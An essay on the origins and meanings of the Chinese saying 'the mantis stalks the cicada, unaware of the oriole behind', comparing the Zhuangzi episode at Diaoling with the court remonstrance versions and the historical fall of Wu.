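# The mantis stalks the cicada, unaware of the oriole behind

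## The saying and its oldest sources

The Chinese saying 螳螂捕蝉，黄雀在后 (*tángláng bǔ chán, huángquè zài hòu*) is usually translated as "the mantis stalks the cicada, unaware of the oriole behind". People use it to describe someone who pursues a gain in front of them and ignores a danger behind them. The image comes from a short tale, more than two thousand years old, about a chain of creatures, each intent on the one in front while another closes in from behind. The chain appears in several early Chinese books, which draw different lessons from it.

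In traditional characters, which older books use, the saying is 螳螂捕蟬，黃雀在後. The Chinese is terser than the English, and word for word it means "mantis catch cicada, yellow bird be at behind". None of the eight characters means "unaware", but anyone who knows the tale understands that the mantis hasn't noticed the bird.

Dictionaries and retellings differ a little on the meaning. Yabla's *táng láng bǔ chán , huáng què zài hòu*, an entry in an online Chinese–English dictionary, defines the saying as "to pursue a narrow gain while neglecting a greater danger". A popular English retelling, 5000yan's *螳螂捕蝉,黄雀在后 (The Mantis Stalks the Cicada)*, gives a narrower meaning, in which a person seeks a gain at other people's expense and does not realise that others are plotting against them. A Chinese newspaper column, *螳螂捕蝉，黄雀在后* (2018), gives the same meaning as the retelling and adds that the person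 is short-sighted. A man who runs into traffic after a banknote fits Yabla's definition but not the retelling's, since no driver is plotting against him.

The older texts support the wider sense. In the version that the Han scholar Liu Xiang included in his *Shuoyuan*, the moral is that all the animals want the gain ahead of them and do not consider the trouble behind. The word for that trouble is 患 (*huàn*), which covers worries and misfortunes of any kind, whether or not someone planned them. The mantis is not scheming either, since it is only hungry.

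The newspaper column calls the saying a *chengyu*, a set phrase that usually has four characters and often has a story behind it. This one is a complete sentence with two halves of four characters each. oson.ca's *螳螂捕蝉,黄雀在后*, an entry in an online idiom dictionary, labels it a complex sentence that works as a clause and marks it as derogatory. A speaker can use it within a longer sentence or on its own to criticize whoever is in the mantis's position. The entry's example comes from Mao Zedong, who set the saying beside the tale of a fisherman who profits from a deadlock.

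Either half can also stand alone. ChinesePod's *螳螂捕蝉* defines the first half in the same words that Yabla uses for the full saying, so a speaker can say only the first half and expect the listener to think of the bird. The second half has changed more in meaning. HanBook's *黄雀在后* defines it as a disturbance in the rear or, more broadly, trouble back at home. That sense suits an army on campaign better than two business rivals, and it is close to what the ancient court storytellers meant.

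### Which bird

The last animal in the saying is a *huangque* (黃雀), literally "yellow bird", which English sources translate as at least four different birds. Yabla and 5000yan have "oriole", though the same Yabla page translates *huangque* on its own as the Eurasian siskin, *Spinus spinus*. Wiktionary's *螳螂捕蟬,黃雀在後* also has "siskin". Rebus Community's *Lesson 12- 吳王欲伐荊*, from a textbook of classical Chinese, has "sparrow", and *Glossary and Vocabulary for Life's Ten Thousand Affairs 8*, a word list for a modern Chinese essay, has "titmouse". Chinese Notes' *Selections from Stories by Liu Xiang* has only "small bird".

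Much of the confusion comes from the word *huangque*. *Que* (雀) is a loose term for sparrows and other small birds, and *huang* only adds that the bird is yellow. Modern bird lists, which an ancient storyteller did not have, tie *huangque* to the siskin, but related birds share the name. On Yabla's page, the Tibetan serin is the "Tibetan *huangque*", and the oriental greenfinch's name also ends in *huangque*.

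The siskin is also an odd choice for a bird that preys on a mantis, because it is a small finch that lives mostly on seeds. Orioles are larger, bright yellow and eat insects, which may be why translators prefer them, although Chinese has a separate word for the oriole, *huangli* (黃鸝). "Oriole" is therefore a convention of translation and does not reliably identify the bird.

In the *Zhuangzi*, the other old book to which dictionaries trace the saying, the bird is a *yique* (異鵲), or "strange magpie", rather than a *huangque*. The words for magpie (鵲) and sparrow (雀) sound the same in modern Mandarin, but they refer to different birds. The newspaper column shows how a retelling can obscure the difference. It quotes the ancient line with the magpie, then retells the story with a beautiful bird that, it explains in brackets, people later took to be a *huangque*.

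### The Zhuangzi and the Shuoyuan

The *Zhuangzi* is a Daoist collection named after Zhuang Zhou, a thinker of the late 4th century BCE who also appears in it as a character. Watson, in his English translation, *Zhuangzi*, traces what is known of Zhuang Zhou's identity to a few facts in a brief notice by the Han historian Sima Qian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi*, scholars have found it hard to confirm any detail of his life from outside the book, apart from later thinkers' discussions of him. The stories in the book, including the mantis episode, also call for scepticism because it uses fantasy so freely. Zhuang Zhou's appearance in the episode doesn't show that he wrote it, let alone that he once saw a magpie go after a mantis.

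Guo Xiang, who died in 312 CE, edited the book into its present form. He cut a collection of fifty-two chapters down to thirty-three and sorted them into the Inner Chapters (1 to 7), the Outer Chapters (8 to 22) and the Miscellaneous Chapters (23 to 33). He assigned only the Inner Chapters to Zhuang Zhou's lifetime, and some scholars now doubt that Zhuang Zhou wrote even those. The mantis story is in chapter 20, "Shanmu" ("The Mountain Tree" in Watson's translation), one of the Outer Chapters, which scholars usually credit to later followers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of who Zhuang Zhou's students were, or whether he had any in a formal sense.

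Liu Xiang (79 to 8 BCE), a Confucian scholar from Pengcheng, now Xuzhou, in eastern China, compiled the *Shuoyuan*, or "Garden of Stories". Chinese Notes credits him with two further collections, the *New Prefaces* and the *Stratagems of the Warring States*. The mantis story is in chapter 9 of the *Shuoyuan*, "Zhengjian" or "Straight Remonstrance". Remonstrance was a subject's formal attempt to talk a ruler out of a mistake, and since it could end in execution, people often did it indirectly. The chapter collects many anecdotes about subjects who took the risk.

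The *Zhuangzi* version was probably written first, although Liu Xiang's story has the earlier setting. His story takes place at the court of Wu, a kingdom that fell in 473 BCE, more than a century before Zhuang Zhou was active, but a story can be written long after the events it describes. Chinese Text Project's *莊子*, an online edition, dates the *Zhuangzi* collection to between 350 and 250 BCE, and even the later date is some 170 years before Liu Xiang was born.

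The weakness of this argument is that the range covers the collection as a whole. A chapter by unnamed followers could date from near the end of that range or later, and other people kept adding to the text before Guo Xiang cut it. Liu Xiang was a compiler, so the anecdote may well be older than his book, and a version of it certainly is. Han Ying, active around 150 BCE, has the minister Sunshu Ao describe the chain to King Zhuang of Chu in the *Hanshi waizhuan*, a collection of anecdotes that Han linked to the *Book of Songs*. The one notable later version is in the *Wuyue chunqiu*, Zhao Ye's history of the rival states of Wu and Yue, and is set at the court of Fuchai, the last king of Wu. Chinese Text Project's *吳越春秋* dates that history to 50 to 100 CE.

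If chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi* dates from about 250 BCE, it is only a century older than Han Ying's version, the first surviving court version. If the chapter is later, the two could be equally old. The *Zhuangzi* version is still more likely to be the oldest written one, but the difference in age is too small to show that the court tales descend from it. Both may go back to a story that people were already telling.

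### The eight characters

Dictionaries tend to trace the saying to a single text. Yabla names the *Zhuangzi*, while Wiktionary and oson.ca name the *Shuoyuan*, but neither telling contains the saying's fixed wording. The *Zhuangzi* line below is the one the newspaper column quotes, and the other two ancient lines come from the Project Gutenberg editions of Han's *韓詩外傳, Vol. 9-10* (2005) and Liu's *說苑, Volume 9-12* (2005).

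| Text | What the mantis does | What the bird does, or where it is |
|---|---|---|
| *Zhuangzi*, chapter 20 | 搏之, "pounces on it" | 從而利之, "follows and profits from it" |
| *Hanshi waizhuan*, chapter 10 | 方欲食蟬, "is just about to eat the cicada" | 黃雀在後, "the *huangque* is behind" |
| *Shuoyuan*, chapter 9 | 欲取蟬, "wants to take the cicada" | 黃雀在其傍, "the *huangque* is at its side" |
| The modern saying | 捕蟬, "catches the cicada" | 黃雀在後, "the *huangque* is behind" |

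The second half of the saying, 黃雀在後, appears character for character in Han Ying, but none of those three dictionaries mentions him. His sentence has 不知, "not knowing", directly before it, so the English "unaware of the oriole behind" is closer to his sentence than to the saying it translates.

In the *Shuoyuan*, the mantis is behind the cicada, but the bird is beside the mantis. The word "behind" returns only in the moral, which places the trouble behind all of them. The modern saying puts the three animals in a straight line, which is easier to remember than a bird off to one side.

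The first half of the saying, 螳螂捕蟬, appears in none of these three tellings. Someone later used the plain verb 捕, "catch", for the mantis and shortened the scene to two matching halves, but it is not known when. The dictionaries trace the story back to an ancient book but give no first use for the eight characters, so a claim that the saying "comes from" the *Zhuangzi* or the *Shuoyuan* is true only of the story.

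### A king without a name

Popular retellings often add details that are not in the old books. 5000yan opens its version in 584 BCE, with King Shoumeng of Wu planning to attack Chu, and cites the "Straight Remonstrance" chapter of the *Shuoyuan* as its source. The chapter contains neither the year nor the name. The passage begins 吳王欲伐荊, "the king of Wu wished to attack Jing" (another name for Chu), and identifies the king only as "the king of Wu".

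Liu Xiang doesn't name the king of Wu in the mantis story, though in another anecdote in the same chapter he names two kings of Wu, Helü and Fuchai, and follows their wars in some detail. He either had no name to give in the mantis story or saw no need for one. 5000yan gives no other source for Shoumeng or for 584 BCE, so neither is reliable.

The other early tellings make a precise date look even less plausible. Han Ying's version, about a century older than Liu Xiang's, has a king of Chu planning to invade Jin, while in Liu Xiang's, Chu is the state that the king of Wu wants to invade. The *Wuyue chunqiu* also sets the scene in Wu, but during Fuchai's reign. Since the king and country change between versions, the anecdote was probably a stock piece of persuasion that storytellers attached to whichever court they needed, rather than a record of a real event.

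The lesson, like the king, changes from version to version. The *Zhuangzi* uses the chain to show what pursuit does to the pursuer, including the man who stands watching. In the court versions, a subject uses it to talk a ruler out of a war. Speakers today mostly use it to describe rivals who watch only each other, which lets a third party outside the contest gain. All three readings fault the mantis, but they differ over what it should have done instead.

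## Zhuangzi's version: the watcher is hunted too

### In the park at Diaoling

In the *Zhuangzi*, the chain includes a man. Zhuang Zhou is wandering in a park at Diaoling when a strange magpie flies in from the south, brushes against his forehead and settles in a chestnut grove. Its wings are seven feet across and its eyes an inch wide. Zhuang Zhou asks what sort of bird has such big wings but gets nowhere, and such big eyes but can't see where it is going. He hitches up his robe, hurries after it and gets his crossbow ready.

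Before he shoots, he notices a cicada enjoying a patch of shade. A mantis is going for the cicada, and the magpie is going for the mantis. The sight frightens him. He exclaims that creatures always get one another into trouble, throws down the crossbow and runs. The gamekeeper takes him for a poacher and chases him, shouting abuse.

At home Zhuang Zhou is in a low mood for three days or three months, depending on the translation. When his disciple Lin Ju asks what is wrong, he answers that he was guarding his form and forgot his body, and that he stared at muddy water and took it for a clear pool. He also quotes his teacher's rule that people should follow the customs of the place they enter. At Diaoling he forgot himself, and the keeper treated him as a criminal.

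His joke about the magpie also applies to him. He has good eyes, but while watching the bird he didn't notice that he was trespassing.

Herbert Giles, a Victorian translator of the *Zhuangzi*, described a popular Chinese woodcut that extends the chain. A tiger is about to spring on the man, and beyond them is a well into which both will fall. The caption is "All is Destiny!", which changes the lesson. Zhuang Zhou goes home and blames himself, but the man in the woodcut has little reason to do so if destiny arranged the whole chain.

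### What each creature forgets

The verb *wang* (忘), "forget", appears once for each animal and three more times in Zhuang Zhou's answer. The Chinese passage, as quoted in *Forgetting* (2025), a study of the word across the *Zhuangzi*, pairs each animal's forgetting with something it gets or sees:

- The cicada gets its shade and forgets its *shen* (身), its body or person.
- The mantis sees a catch and forgets its *xing* (形), its physical form.
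- The magpie sees a profit and forgets its *zhen* (真), what is true or genuine in it.

To forget one's body here is to forget that something else can eat it. The mantis hides behind cover as it attacks, so it knows that its body can give it away, but it thinks only about whether the cicada can see it and overlooks the magpie.

The Chinese text has no word for danger here, so translators add the idea. James Legge, another Victorian, wrote that the cicada forgot "its (care for its) body", and Watson put "the possibility of danger to" in square brackets. Giles made the cicada "forgetful of all else", which reverses the meaning, because the cicada has forgotten only itself.

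The magpie's *zhen* is harder to translate. Legge explained it as an instinct of preservation, Giles as the bird's nature and Watson as its "true self". Graham, in *Chuang Tzu*, has "truest prompting". The magpie is careless in Legge's version and sounds spiritually lost in Watson's, but for a wild bird these mean much the same thing. Giles added that the magpie flew so close to a man because it had forgotten its nature.

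Zhuang Zhou answers that he forgot his *shen* (body), as the cicada did. He then says that someone wandered into the chestnut grove and forgot their *zhen*. The Chinese leaves out the subject of this clause, and translators disagree about who it is. Legge, Giles and Watson all chose the magpie. Graham chose Zhuang Zhou, and so did Philip J. Ivanhoe, whose article *Zhuangzi's Conversion Experience* (1991) is the main study of what the episode taught him. Graham and Ivanhoe are probably right, because the clause closely matches an earlier one in which Zhuang Zhou wanders at Diaoling and forgets his *shen*, and because he is explaining his own gloom. On their reading, he admits to making both the cicada's mistake and the magpie's.

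Forgetting is sometimes good in the *Zhuangzi*. In chapter 6, Yan Hui, a disciple of Confucius, lets go of his limbs, his senses and his form, and calls this "sitting and forgetting". Confucius admires it so much that he asks to become Yan Hui's follower. In chapter 19, people forget their feet when their shoes fit. According to *Forgetting*, the good kind clears away fixed opinions and turns people towards the Dao, the Way, while the bad kind comes from chasing gain or fame. The mantis forgets its form because it wants the cicada, whereas Yan Hui has no preferences left when he forgets his. The lesson of Diaoling is therefore narrower than "never stop thinking about your body".

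### Pity or fear, months or days

In the grove, Zhuang Zhou exclaims 物固相累，二類相召也, word for word "things inherently mutually entangle, two kinds mutually summon". The verb translated as "entangle", *lei* (累), can mean to tie, to burden or to drag someone into trouble. The cicada attracts the mantis, the mantis attracts the magpie, the magpie attracts Zhuang Zhou, and his hunting brings the keeper.

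| Chinese | Legge | Giles | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 怵然, his reaction | "with an emotion of pity" | "with a sigh" | "shuddering at the sight" |
| 物固相累 | "things bring evil on one another" | "how creatures injure one another" | "things do nothing but make trouble for one another" |
| 二類相召 | "each of these creatures invited its own calamity" | "Loss follows the pursuit of gain" | "one creature calling down disaster on another" |
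| 守形而忘身 | he guarded his "person" and forgot himself | he kept his "physical frame" and lost sight of his "real self" | he clung to "outward form" and forgot his "own body" |
| Afterwards | three months away from his courtyard | three months indoors | three months of looking unhappy |

Legge's "pity" changes the scene most. It makes Zhuang Zhou an onlooker who feels sorry for the animals, and Legge says in a footnote that he likes him better for sparing the bird. But *chu* (怵) normally means fear, and Watson's shudder, unlike pity, explains why Zhuang Zhou runs away.

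The three translations also disagree about who is to blame. In Legge's version each animal has brought trouble on itself, while in Watson's each brings it on another. Giles seems to have taken the "two kinds" as gain and loss, which turns an outburst about animals into a general law. Graham's "one kind calls up another" is closer to the Chinese and leaves open who is to blame.

Accounts of the low mood differ because of two words. The first is *ting* (庭), "courtyard". Legge and Giles took the phrase 不庭 to mean that Zhuang Zhou stayed out of his courtyard or stayed indoors, while Watson adopted a correction by the Qing scholar Wang Niansun and took it to mean that he was unhappy. The second is the unit of time. "Month" (月) and "day" (日) look alike, and Legge, who printed "months", noted a conjecture that it should be "days". Ivanhoe and Graham both have three days. Graham chose this even though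 he argued that the episode changed Zhuang Zhou's life, and three months would suit a man rethinking his life better than one who was embarrassed.

### What Zhuang Zhou learned

Ivanhoe reads the episode as a warning about distraction, in which the chain shows Zhuang Zhou that desire can blind a creature to the world around it. He argues that people can't get rid of their desires but can keep to a natural state in which "one's desires do not obscure one's awareness" (quoted in Gates 2002, a student summary of the article). The best support for this reading is that the mantis and the magpie each see a gain and forget themselves. The muddy water also fits, because Zhuang Zhou was looking hard the whole time but not seeing clearly.

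Ivanhoe was answering three other scholars. The French sinologist Henri Maspero held that the experience made Zhuang Zhou rid himself of all desires. In support, he could cite the crossbow that Zhuang Zhou throws away, and the mantis and the magpie, which are both undone by seeing a gain. According to Gates, Ivanhoe replied that Zhuangzi regards basic desires as natural and therefore good. *Forgetting* cites similar evidence from chapter 10, where people in an age of perfect virtue enjoy their food and clothes, and concludes that the fault is "inordinate" pursuit. But that study reads the *Zhuangzi* as one coherent work. If different people wrote chapters 10 and 20, as many scholars think, chapter 10 is weak evidence for what chapter 20 means.

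The cicada is better evidence against Maspero because it is in the story itself. It wants only to rest in the shade, which an insect can hardly give up. The word "inordinate" also fits the cicada poorly, since resting in the shade isn't excessive. Ivanhoe's wording fits better, because even a modest comfort can take up all of a creature's attention.

Graham's reading is the most ambitious. He saw the Zhuang Zhou of this story as a teacher in the school of Yang Zhu, who held that the life and health of the body matter more than possessions. The school's followers hoped to stay safe by avoiding entanglements. At Diaoling, Zhuang Zhou loses that hope when he discovers that entanglement is part of how things are. Graham wondered whether the story preserves a memory of a "crisis of conversion", an idea he credited to a conversation with Lee H. Yearley. On this theory, Zhuang Zhou then stopped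 being concerned with his own survival and made peace with death, the theme of chapter 6.

Several details support Graham's theory. This is the only story in which Zhuang Zhou has doubts, and the only one that gives him both a named disciple and a teacher of his own. It also uses his full name, while most of the others use the respectful "Zhuangzi", so Graham thought it might belong to an earlier stage of his life. The theory would also explain the odd phrase about guarding the form. A man who has just been chasing a bird with a crossbow wouldn't normally call that looking after his body, but a teacher of bodily self-preservation might well describe his whole way of life that way.

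According to Gates, Ivanhoe objected that making peace with death seems to teach people to disregard the importance of life. A simpler objection is that nobody makes peace with anything in this story. Zhuang Zhou is still gloomy when it ends, and he is sorry that he forgot his body, not that he cared about it too much. Graham had to take the happy ending from another chapter. He called his outline of Zhuang Zhou's life speculation and thought most of the stories might date from as late as the 2nd century BCE, long after Zhuang Zhou's death.

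The third scholar, David S. Nivison, blamed Zhuang Zhou's "philosophy of withdrawal". On this reading, Zhuang Zhou is so absorbed in watching the three animals that he loses touch with his own situation. The line about staring at muddy water is the best evidence for it. Ivanhoe replied that this "is not true to the story", since Zhuang Zhou has his insight before the gamekeeper sees him. "Withdrawal" is also an odd word for what he was doing, since he was pursuing the magpie with a loaded crossbow before he watched anything.

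### The gamekeeper and the rule

Any account of the lesson has to explain why Zhuang Zhou is in the chain himself. He sees three animals making the same mistake, realises that he is making it too, and runs before he knows the keeper is behind him. This fits Ivanhoe's reading well, because the insight is about a pattern of attention and doesn't depend on a particular threat. Maspero's reading can also explain Zhuang Zhou's place in the chain, since he wanted the bird.

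The insight doesn't get Zhuangzi out of trouble. He drops the crossbow and leaves, but the keeper chases him anyway because he is already in the grove. Ivanhoe could correctly answer that the insight came too late, but Graham's idea that entanglement is built into things explains the chase more directly, since a creature that stops hunting may still have to deal with whatever its hunting has attracted.

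The keeper also differs from the other pursuers. He is guarding the chestnuts, and nothing in the story suggests that he wants a gain or forgets himself. Zhuang Zhou risks disgrace for breaking a rule, rather than being eaten like the insects, and this helps to explain why he ends by quoting a rule.

That rule, 入其俗，從其俗, means roughly "on entering a place's customs, follow its customs". Watson's translation tells Zhuang Zhou to "go among the vulgar" and follow their rules, which sounds condescending. Graham's "If it's the custom there, do as you're told" better suits a trespasser. The text doesn't name the teacher. Giles noted that some books outside the Confucian canon credit the saying to Confucius, but he thought Zhuang Zhou's master could only be Laozi. Graham took the teacher for a follower of Yang Zhu.

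The rule is awkward for Maspero and Graham. A man without desires wouldn't be in the grove, and a man at peace with death would have little reason to brood over a gamekeeper's scolding. Graham considered a much plainer moral, "Be more careful in future", which the rule supports better than it supports a conversion. The rule also gives Nivison his strongest argument, since someone who thinks of himself as an observer of the world can easily forget that its rules apply to him. Ivanhoe's point about timing still counts against Nivison.

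The rule fits Ivanhoe's reading if awareness covers customs and fences as well as predators. Zhuang Zhou had learned the rule from his teacher, but he forgot it along with everything else while he was pursuing the magpie. In the Chinese, he introduces the rule with *qie* (且), "moreover", so it adds to his confession about forgetting rather than replacing it. The most likely lesson is therefore Ivanhoe's, with the addition that a person's surroundings include other people and their expectations.

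The passage before this one in chapter 20 describes a bird that manages both. Confucius praises the swallow as the wisest bird. It doesn't look twice at an unsuitable place, and if it drops its food, it leaves it and flies on. It is wary of people, yet it lives among them. An editor may have put the two passages together, so the swallow passage isn't proof of what the Diaoling story meant. But the swallow still needs to eat, which counts against Maspero, and it stays safe by being alert while living among people.

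## The court versions: look behind you before you attack

### Three wet mornings

Zhuang Zhou noticed his own mistake at Diaoling, but in the court versions someone else has to point out the ruler's mistake, and the ruler has threatened to kill anyone who does.

In Liu's version, the king of Wu wants to attack Chu and tells his attendants that anyone who objects will die. A young attendant wants to object but doesn't dare. For three mornings, he tucks pellets into his robe, takes a bow that shoots them and wanders the rear garden until the dew has soaked his clothes. The king asks why he goes to the trouble of getting so wet.

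The youth answers that there is a tree in the garden with a cicada on it. The cicada sits high up, crying mournfully and drinking dew, and doesn't know that a mantis is behind it. The mantis crouches to take the cicada and doesn't know that a *huangque* is at its side. The *huangque* stretches its neck to peck the mantis and doesn't know that a pellet is below it. All three are intent on the gain in front of them and don't look back at the trouble behind. The king says "Excellent!" and disbands his army.

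The youth has no name in the story. Brandt (1927), in *Introduction to Literary Chinese*, made him a courtier named "Shao-ju-tzu", but that is just the Chinese for "young boy" (少孺子). Rebus Community calls him "a certain boy". His low status suits the story, since a general would have had less need to make his point indirectly.

### Why the king has to ask

The king has banned objections to the war, so the youth waits to be asked about his wet clothes, a subject the ban doesn't cover. He never mentions Chu, the army or the king, and his moral covers only "these three", meaning the animals. The king has to apply it to himself, and he would have to admit that he had done so before he could punish the youth.

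Persuaders often asked a ruler to consider a matter without stating the conclusion, so that the ruler could feel he had thought of it himself. Stanford University's *Zhàn Guó Cè 戰國策 Strategems of the Warring States*, a set of annotated extracts from an old collection of political anecdotes, explains this habit in its notes on another story.

Although Liu's chapter is called "Straight Remonstrance", its introduction favors the indirect kind, which it has Confucius choose from a list of five (straight, deferential, loyal, blunt and indirect). It argues that a minister should put himself in danger by objecting rather than endanger the ruler by keeping quiet, but that his remonstrance achieves nothing if he dies and the ruler doesn't change. A wise minister therefore judges the ruler and the moment. The introduction compares Xie Ye, whom Duke Ling of Chen killed for objecting, with Cao Ji, who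 objected three times and then left. It calls both men worthy but says that only Cao Ji acted according to ritual.

The death threat is a stock opening. Six other anecdotes in the chapter have a ruler or lord who threatens to kill people for giving unwelcome advice, and one of them makes nearly the same argument as the mantis story. Zhao Jianzi is marching against Qi when a soldier named Gonglu bursts out laughing at him. Zhao Jianzi orders him to explain himself or die. Gonglu describes a neighbour who went to the fields with his wife, saw a woman among the mulberry trees and ran after her. He failed to catch her, and came back to find that his wife had left him in a rage. Zhao Jianzi says that he too would be left with nothing if he lost his own state while attacking another, and he takes the army home. Zhao Jianzi states the conclusion himself, whereas the king of Wu says only "Excellent!"

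### Other kings, other chains

Two other works put the chain into a speech at court. A third, the *Zhanguoce* ("Stratagems of the Warring States"), has a related speech by Zhuang Xin.

| Work | Speaker and ruler | The creatures | Enemy named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shuoyuan* | A young attendant, to an unnamed king of Wu | Cicada, mantis, *huangque*, then a pellet | None | The king calls off the war |
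| *Hanshi waizhuan* | Sunshu Ao, to King Zhuang of Chu | Cicada, mantis, *huangque*, boy, then a pit | None | Chu stays safe and Jin has peace |
| *Wuyue chunqiu* | The crown prince, to King Fuchai of Wu | Cicada, mantis, *huangque*, the prince, then a pit | Yue | Fuchai marches anyway and Yue invades |
| *Zhanguoce* | Zhuang Xin, to King Xiang of Chu | No chain: a dragonfly, a *huangque* and a swan, each with its own hunter | Qin | The king trembles and gives him a title |

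Han's version is much more direct than Liu's. Sunshu Ao declares that a son too afraid of the whip to correct his father isn't filial, and that a minister too afraid of the axe to correct his ruler isn't loyal. Then he goes in and does what the king has forbidden. After the animals he adds a boy, who is aiming up at the bird and doesn't notice a deep pit in front of him and a hole behind. He also explains the lesson himself, saying that rulers behave like this too, not only insects and common people, and that the king covets Jin's land.

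The pit is in front of the boy, which fits badly with a moral about harm from behind, but it broadens the argument. The boy can fall in even though nothing is hunting him, just as a war can ruin the attacker even if no third state joins in.

In the *Wuyue chunqiu*, Fuchai has driven his best adviser, Wu Zixu, to suicide. He is planning another campaign in the north and has forbidden objections. Crown Prince You comes in from the garden with a pellet bow and wet clothes. He describes the chain of cicada, mantis and bird, and adds that he was so intent on the bird that he fell into a pit himself. When Fuchai calls this the height of folly, the prince replies that there is a greater one. He says that Qi attacked Lu without thinking of Wu, and that Wu is now going to attack Qi without thinking of Yue, which will destroy Wu. This is the fullest version of the argument, and the only one of the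 four in which the ruler ignores it.

Zhuang Xin first warned King Xiang plainly that he would lose his capital because of his favourites and his pleasures, and the king asked him whether he was senile. After Qin took the capital in 278 BCE, the king sent for Zhuang Xin. In the speech that follows, a dragonfly thinks it is safe because it has no quarrel with anyone, but a boy catches it with a sticky thread. The *huangque*, here a victim and an eater of grain, makes the same mistake, and a young nobleman shoots it. Zhuang Xin then turns to a swan, a marquis of Cai and finally the king, who has been enjoying himself with his favourites while Qin plots against him.

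These creatures are complacent rather than greedy. A dragonfly that thinks it has no enemies and a king who spends his time on outings both need to notice that someone may want to harm them even if they have done nothing to provoke it. Advice not to attack would not help them with this.

### Is anyone behind the king?

In Liu's story, the king is meant to reason from the animals to himself. Each animal wants something in front of it and has something dangerous behind it. The king also wants something in front of him, so he should expect danger behind him too. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the youth chose a tree on which every creature had a hunter. A mantis on another tree might have caught its cicada and lived.

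The *Shuoyuan* contains a good defence of analogy, and it happens to involve the youth's weapon. In chapter 11, a king of Liang asks the thinker Huizi to speak plainly and stop using comparisons. Huizi asks him to imagine a man who doesn't know what a *dan* (彈) is. It would be useless to tell him that a *dan* is like a *dan*, but he would understand if told that it is like a bow with a bamboo string. A speaker, Huizi concludes, has to use what people know to explain what they don't. (The youth carries a *dan* in the garden. Brandt translated it as "crossbow" and Rebus Community as "slingshot", but Huizi's description supports "pellet bow".)

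Huizi is right that a comparison can explain something unfamiliar, but a man who has learned what a pellet bow looks like still doesn't know whether anyone is pointing one at him. Similarly, a king can learn from the mantis story what it would mean to have an enemy behind him, but he needs scouts and envoys to find out whether he has one.

5000yan's retelling adds an explanation before the youth appears. Some ministers think that Wu could beat Chu but that other states might invade while Wu's defences were weak. Liu's text has no such ministers. The addition makes the king's decision easier to understand, though the retelling still doesn't name a particular state.

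Su Dai's fable in the *Zhanguoce* shows how a speaker could name the threat. Zhao is about to attack Yan, and Su Dai tells King Hui of Zhao about a clam that clamps its shell on the beak of a bird pecking at it. Neither will let go, so a fisherman takes both. If Zhao and Yan wear each other out, Su Dai says, he fears that powerful Qin will be the fisherman. King Hui could check this warning by asking how strong Qin was and how long the war might last. He also had reason to be suspicious, because Su Dai was speaking for Yan.

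A king may be right to attack even with a real enemy behind him. The mantis risks its life for one meal, so the danger plainly outweighs the gain, but a king has to weigh the two. A king who called off every war because of the mantis story would have missed two victories. Wu invaded Chu in 506 BCE and seized its capital. Yue raided Wu from behind the next year, while Wu's army was still away, but Wu survived and a decade later was strong enough to crush Yue. King Zhuang of Chu, whom Sunshu Ao talks out of attacking Jin in Han's story, fought Jin at Bi in 597 BCE and won.

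The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that a ruler should find out who could attack while the army is away and use that to decide whether to send it. An army that marches away can't defend its own capital, and a ruler who is thinking about conquest may forget to check for this danger.

### The fall of Wu

Fuchai is the best historical case for the warning. The *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches and stories arranged by state, gives a detailed early account of his reign. Henry's *Tales From Wú and Yuè* includes part of the *Guoyu* in English. Fuchai defeated Yue in 494 BCE, two years after his father died from a wound he received fighting Yue. Goujian, the king of Yue, retreated to a mountain with five thousand soldiers and offered to serve Wu. Wu Zixu urged Fuchai to destroy Yue, saying that two such states, hemmed in by the same rivers, could not both survive. Yue sent eight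 beautiful women to Wu's chief counsellor, who argued for mercy, and Fuchai made peace.

Fuchai then turned north against Qi. In Liu's account, Wu Zixu told him that Yue was a disease of the heart and belly, while Qi was only a skin complaint. Fuchai attacked Qi anyway and won, and their quarrel ended in Wu Zixu's suicide. As he died, Wu Zixu asked for his eyes to be hung on the city's eastern gate so that he could watch Yue's army arrive.

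In 482 BCE Fuchai took his army north to Huangchi, where he hoped the other rulers would recognise him as their leader. Yue sent one force up the Huai River to cut off his return. Another force broke through the outer wall of his capital, burned the Gusu Tower and took away his great boats. Fuchai heard the news while he was disputing the leadership with Jin, and stayed to press his claim. Yue destroyed Wu in 473 BCE.

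The raid appears outside the stories too, in the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a terse chronicle of the state of Lu, which lists it under 482 BCE. In the Chinese Text Project edition, which mixes the chronicle with an early commentary, the entry records the meeting at Huangchi and ends with four characters, 於越入吳, "Yue entered Wu". The commentator writes at length about Fuchai's rank and his wish for a proper cap, but doesn't mention the raid.

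The raid fits the parable well, since Fuchai was reaching for a prize in front of him when Yue attacked from behind. But unlike the mantis, which doesn't know about the bird, Fuchai had heard about Yue for years. Looking behind him might not have helped, because Goujian appeared to be an ally. He had served Fuchai humbly, marching ahead of him in processions, and in Liu's account he even brought troops to help Wu against Qi.

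The youth's remedy was to send the army home, but Wu Zixu wanted to send it against Yue first. A ruler who accepts that there is danger behind him may still go to war, but against a different enemy.

Han gives another explanation for the fall of Wu in the same chapter as Sunshu Ao's speech. Marquis Wen of Wei asks a minister why Wu perished, and the minister answers that it fought many wars and won them. This puzzles the marquis, who thinks of victories as a blessing. The minister replies that constant war exhausts the people and constant victory makes the ruler arrogant. On this account Wu's successes ruined it, and guarding the capital better would not have solved either problem. The two explanations are compatible, since a tired country is easier to invade, but many causes besides an unguarded rear could have contributed in the nine years between the raid and Wu's end.

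### Stories that already know the ending

These anecdotes are good evidence of how people argued about war, but weak evidence that the advice works. *Didactic Narrative and the Art of Self-Strengthening* (2022), a study of a bamboo manuscript about Goujian, treats such stories as history told to teach a lesson. Their tellers could change details to suit the lesson. Han says that Yue was able to attack three years after Wu Zixu's death. Liu has Yue attack after more than ten years and merges the raid with the final defeat, so that Fuchai hurries home, loses and kills himself.

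The crown prince's warning looks like one of these changes. In the *Guoyu*, Yue defeats Prince You while Fuchai is away, and the account of the campaign doesn't mention a cicada. Zhao Ye, writing centuries later, had the prince give the warning and added wet clothes like the attendant's and a pit like Sunshu Ao's. *Spring and Autumn Annals of Wu and Yue* is a full English translation of Zhao Ye's book. A review of the translation in *Book Reviews* suggests that the original, which combines many sources, is probably the first Chinese novel.

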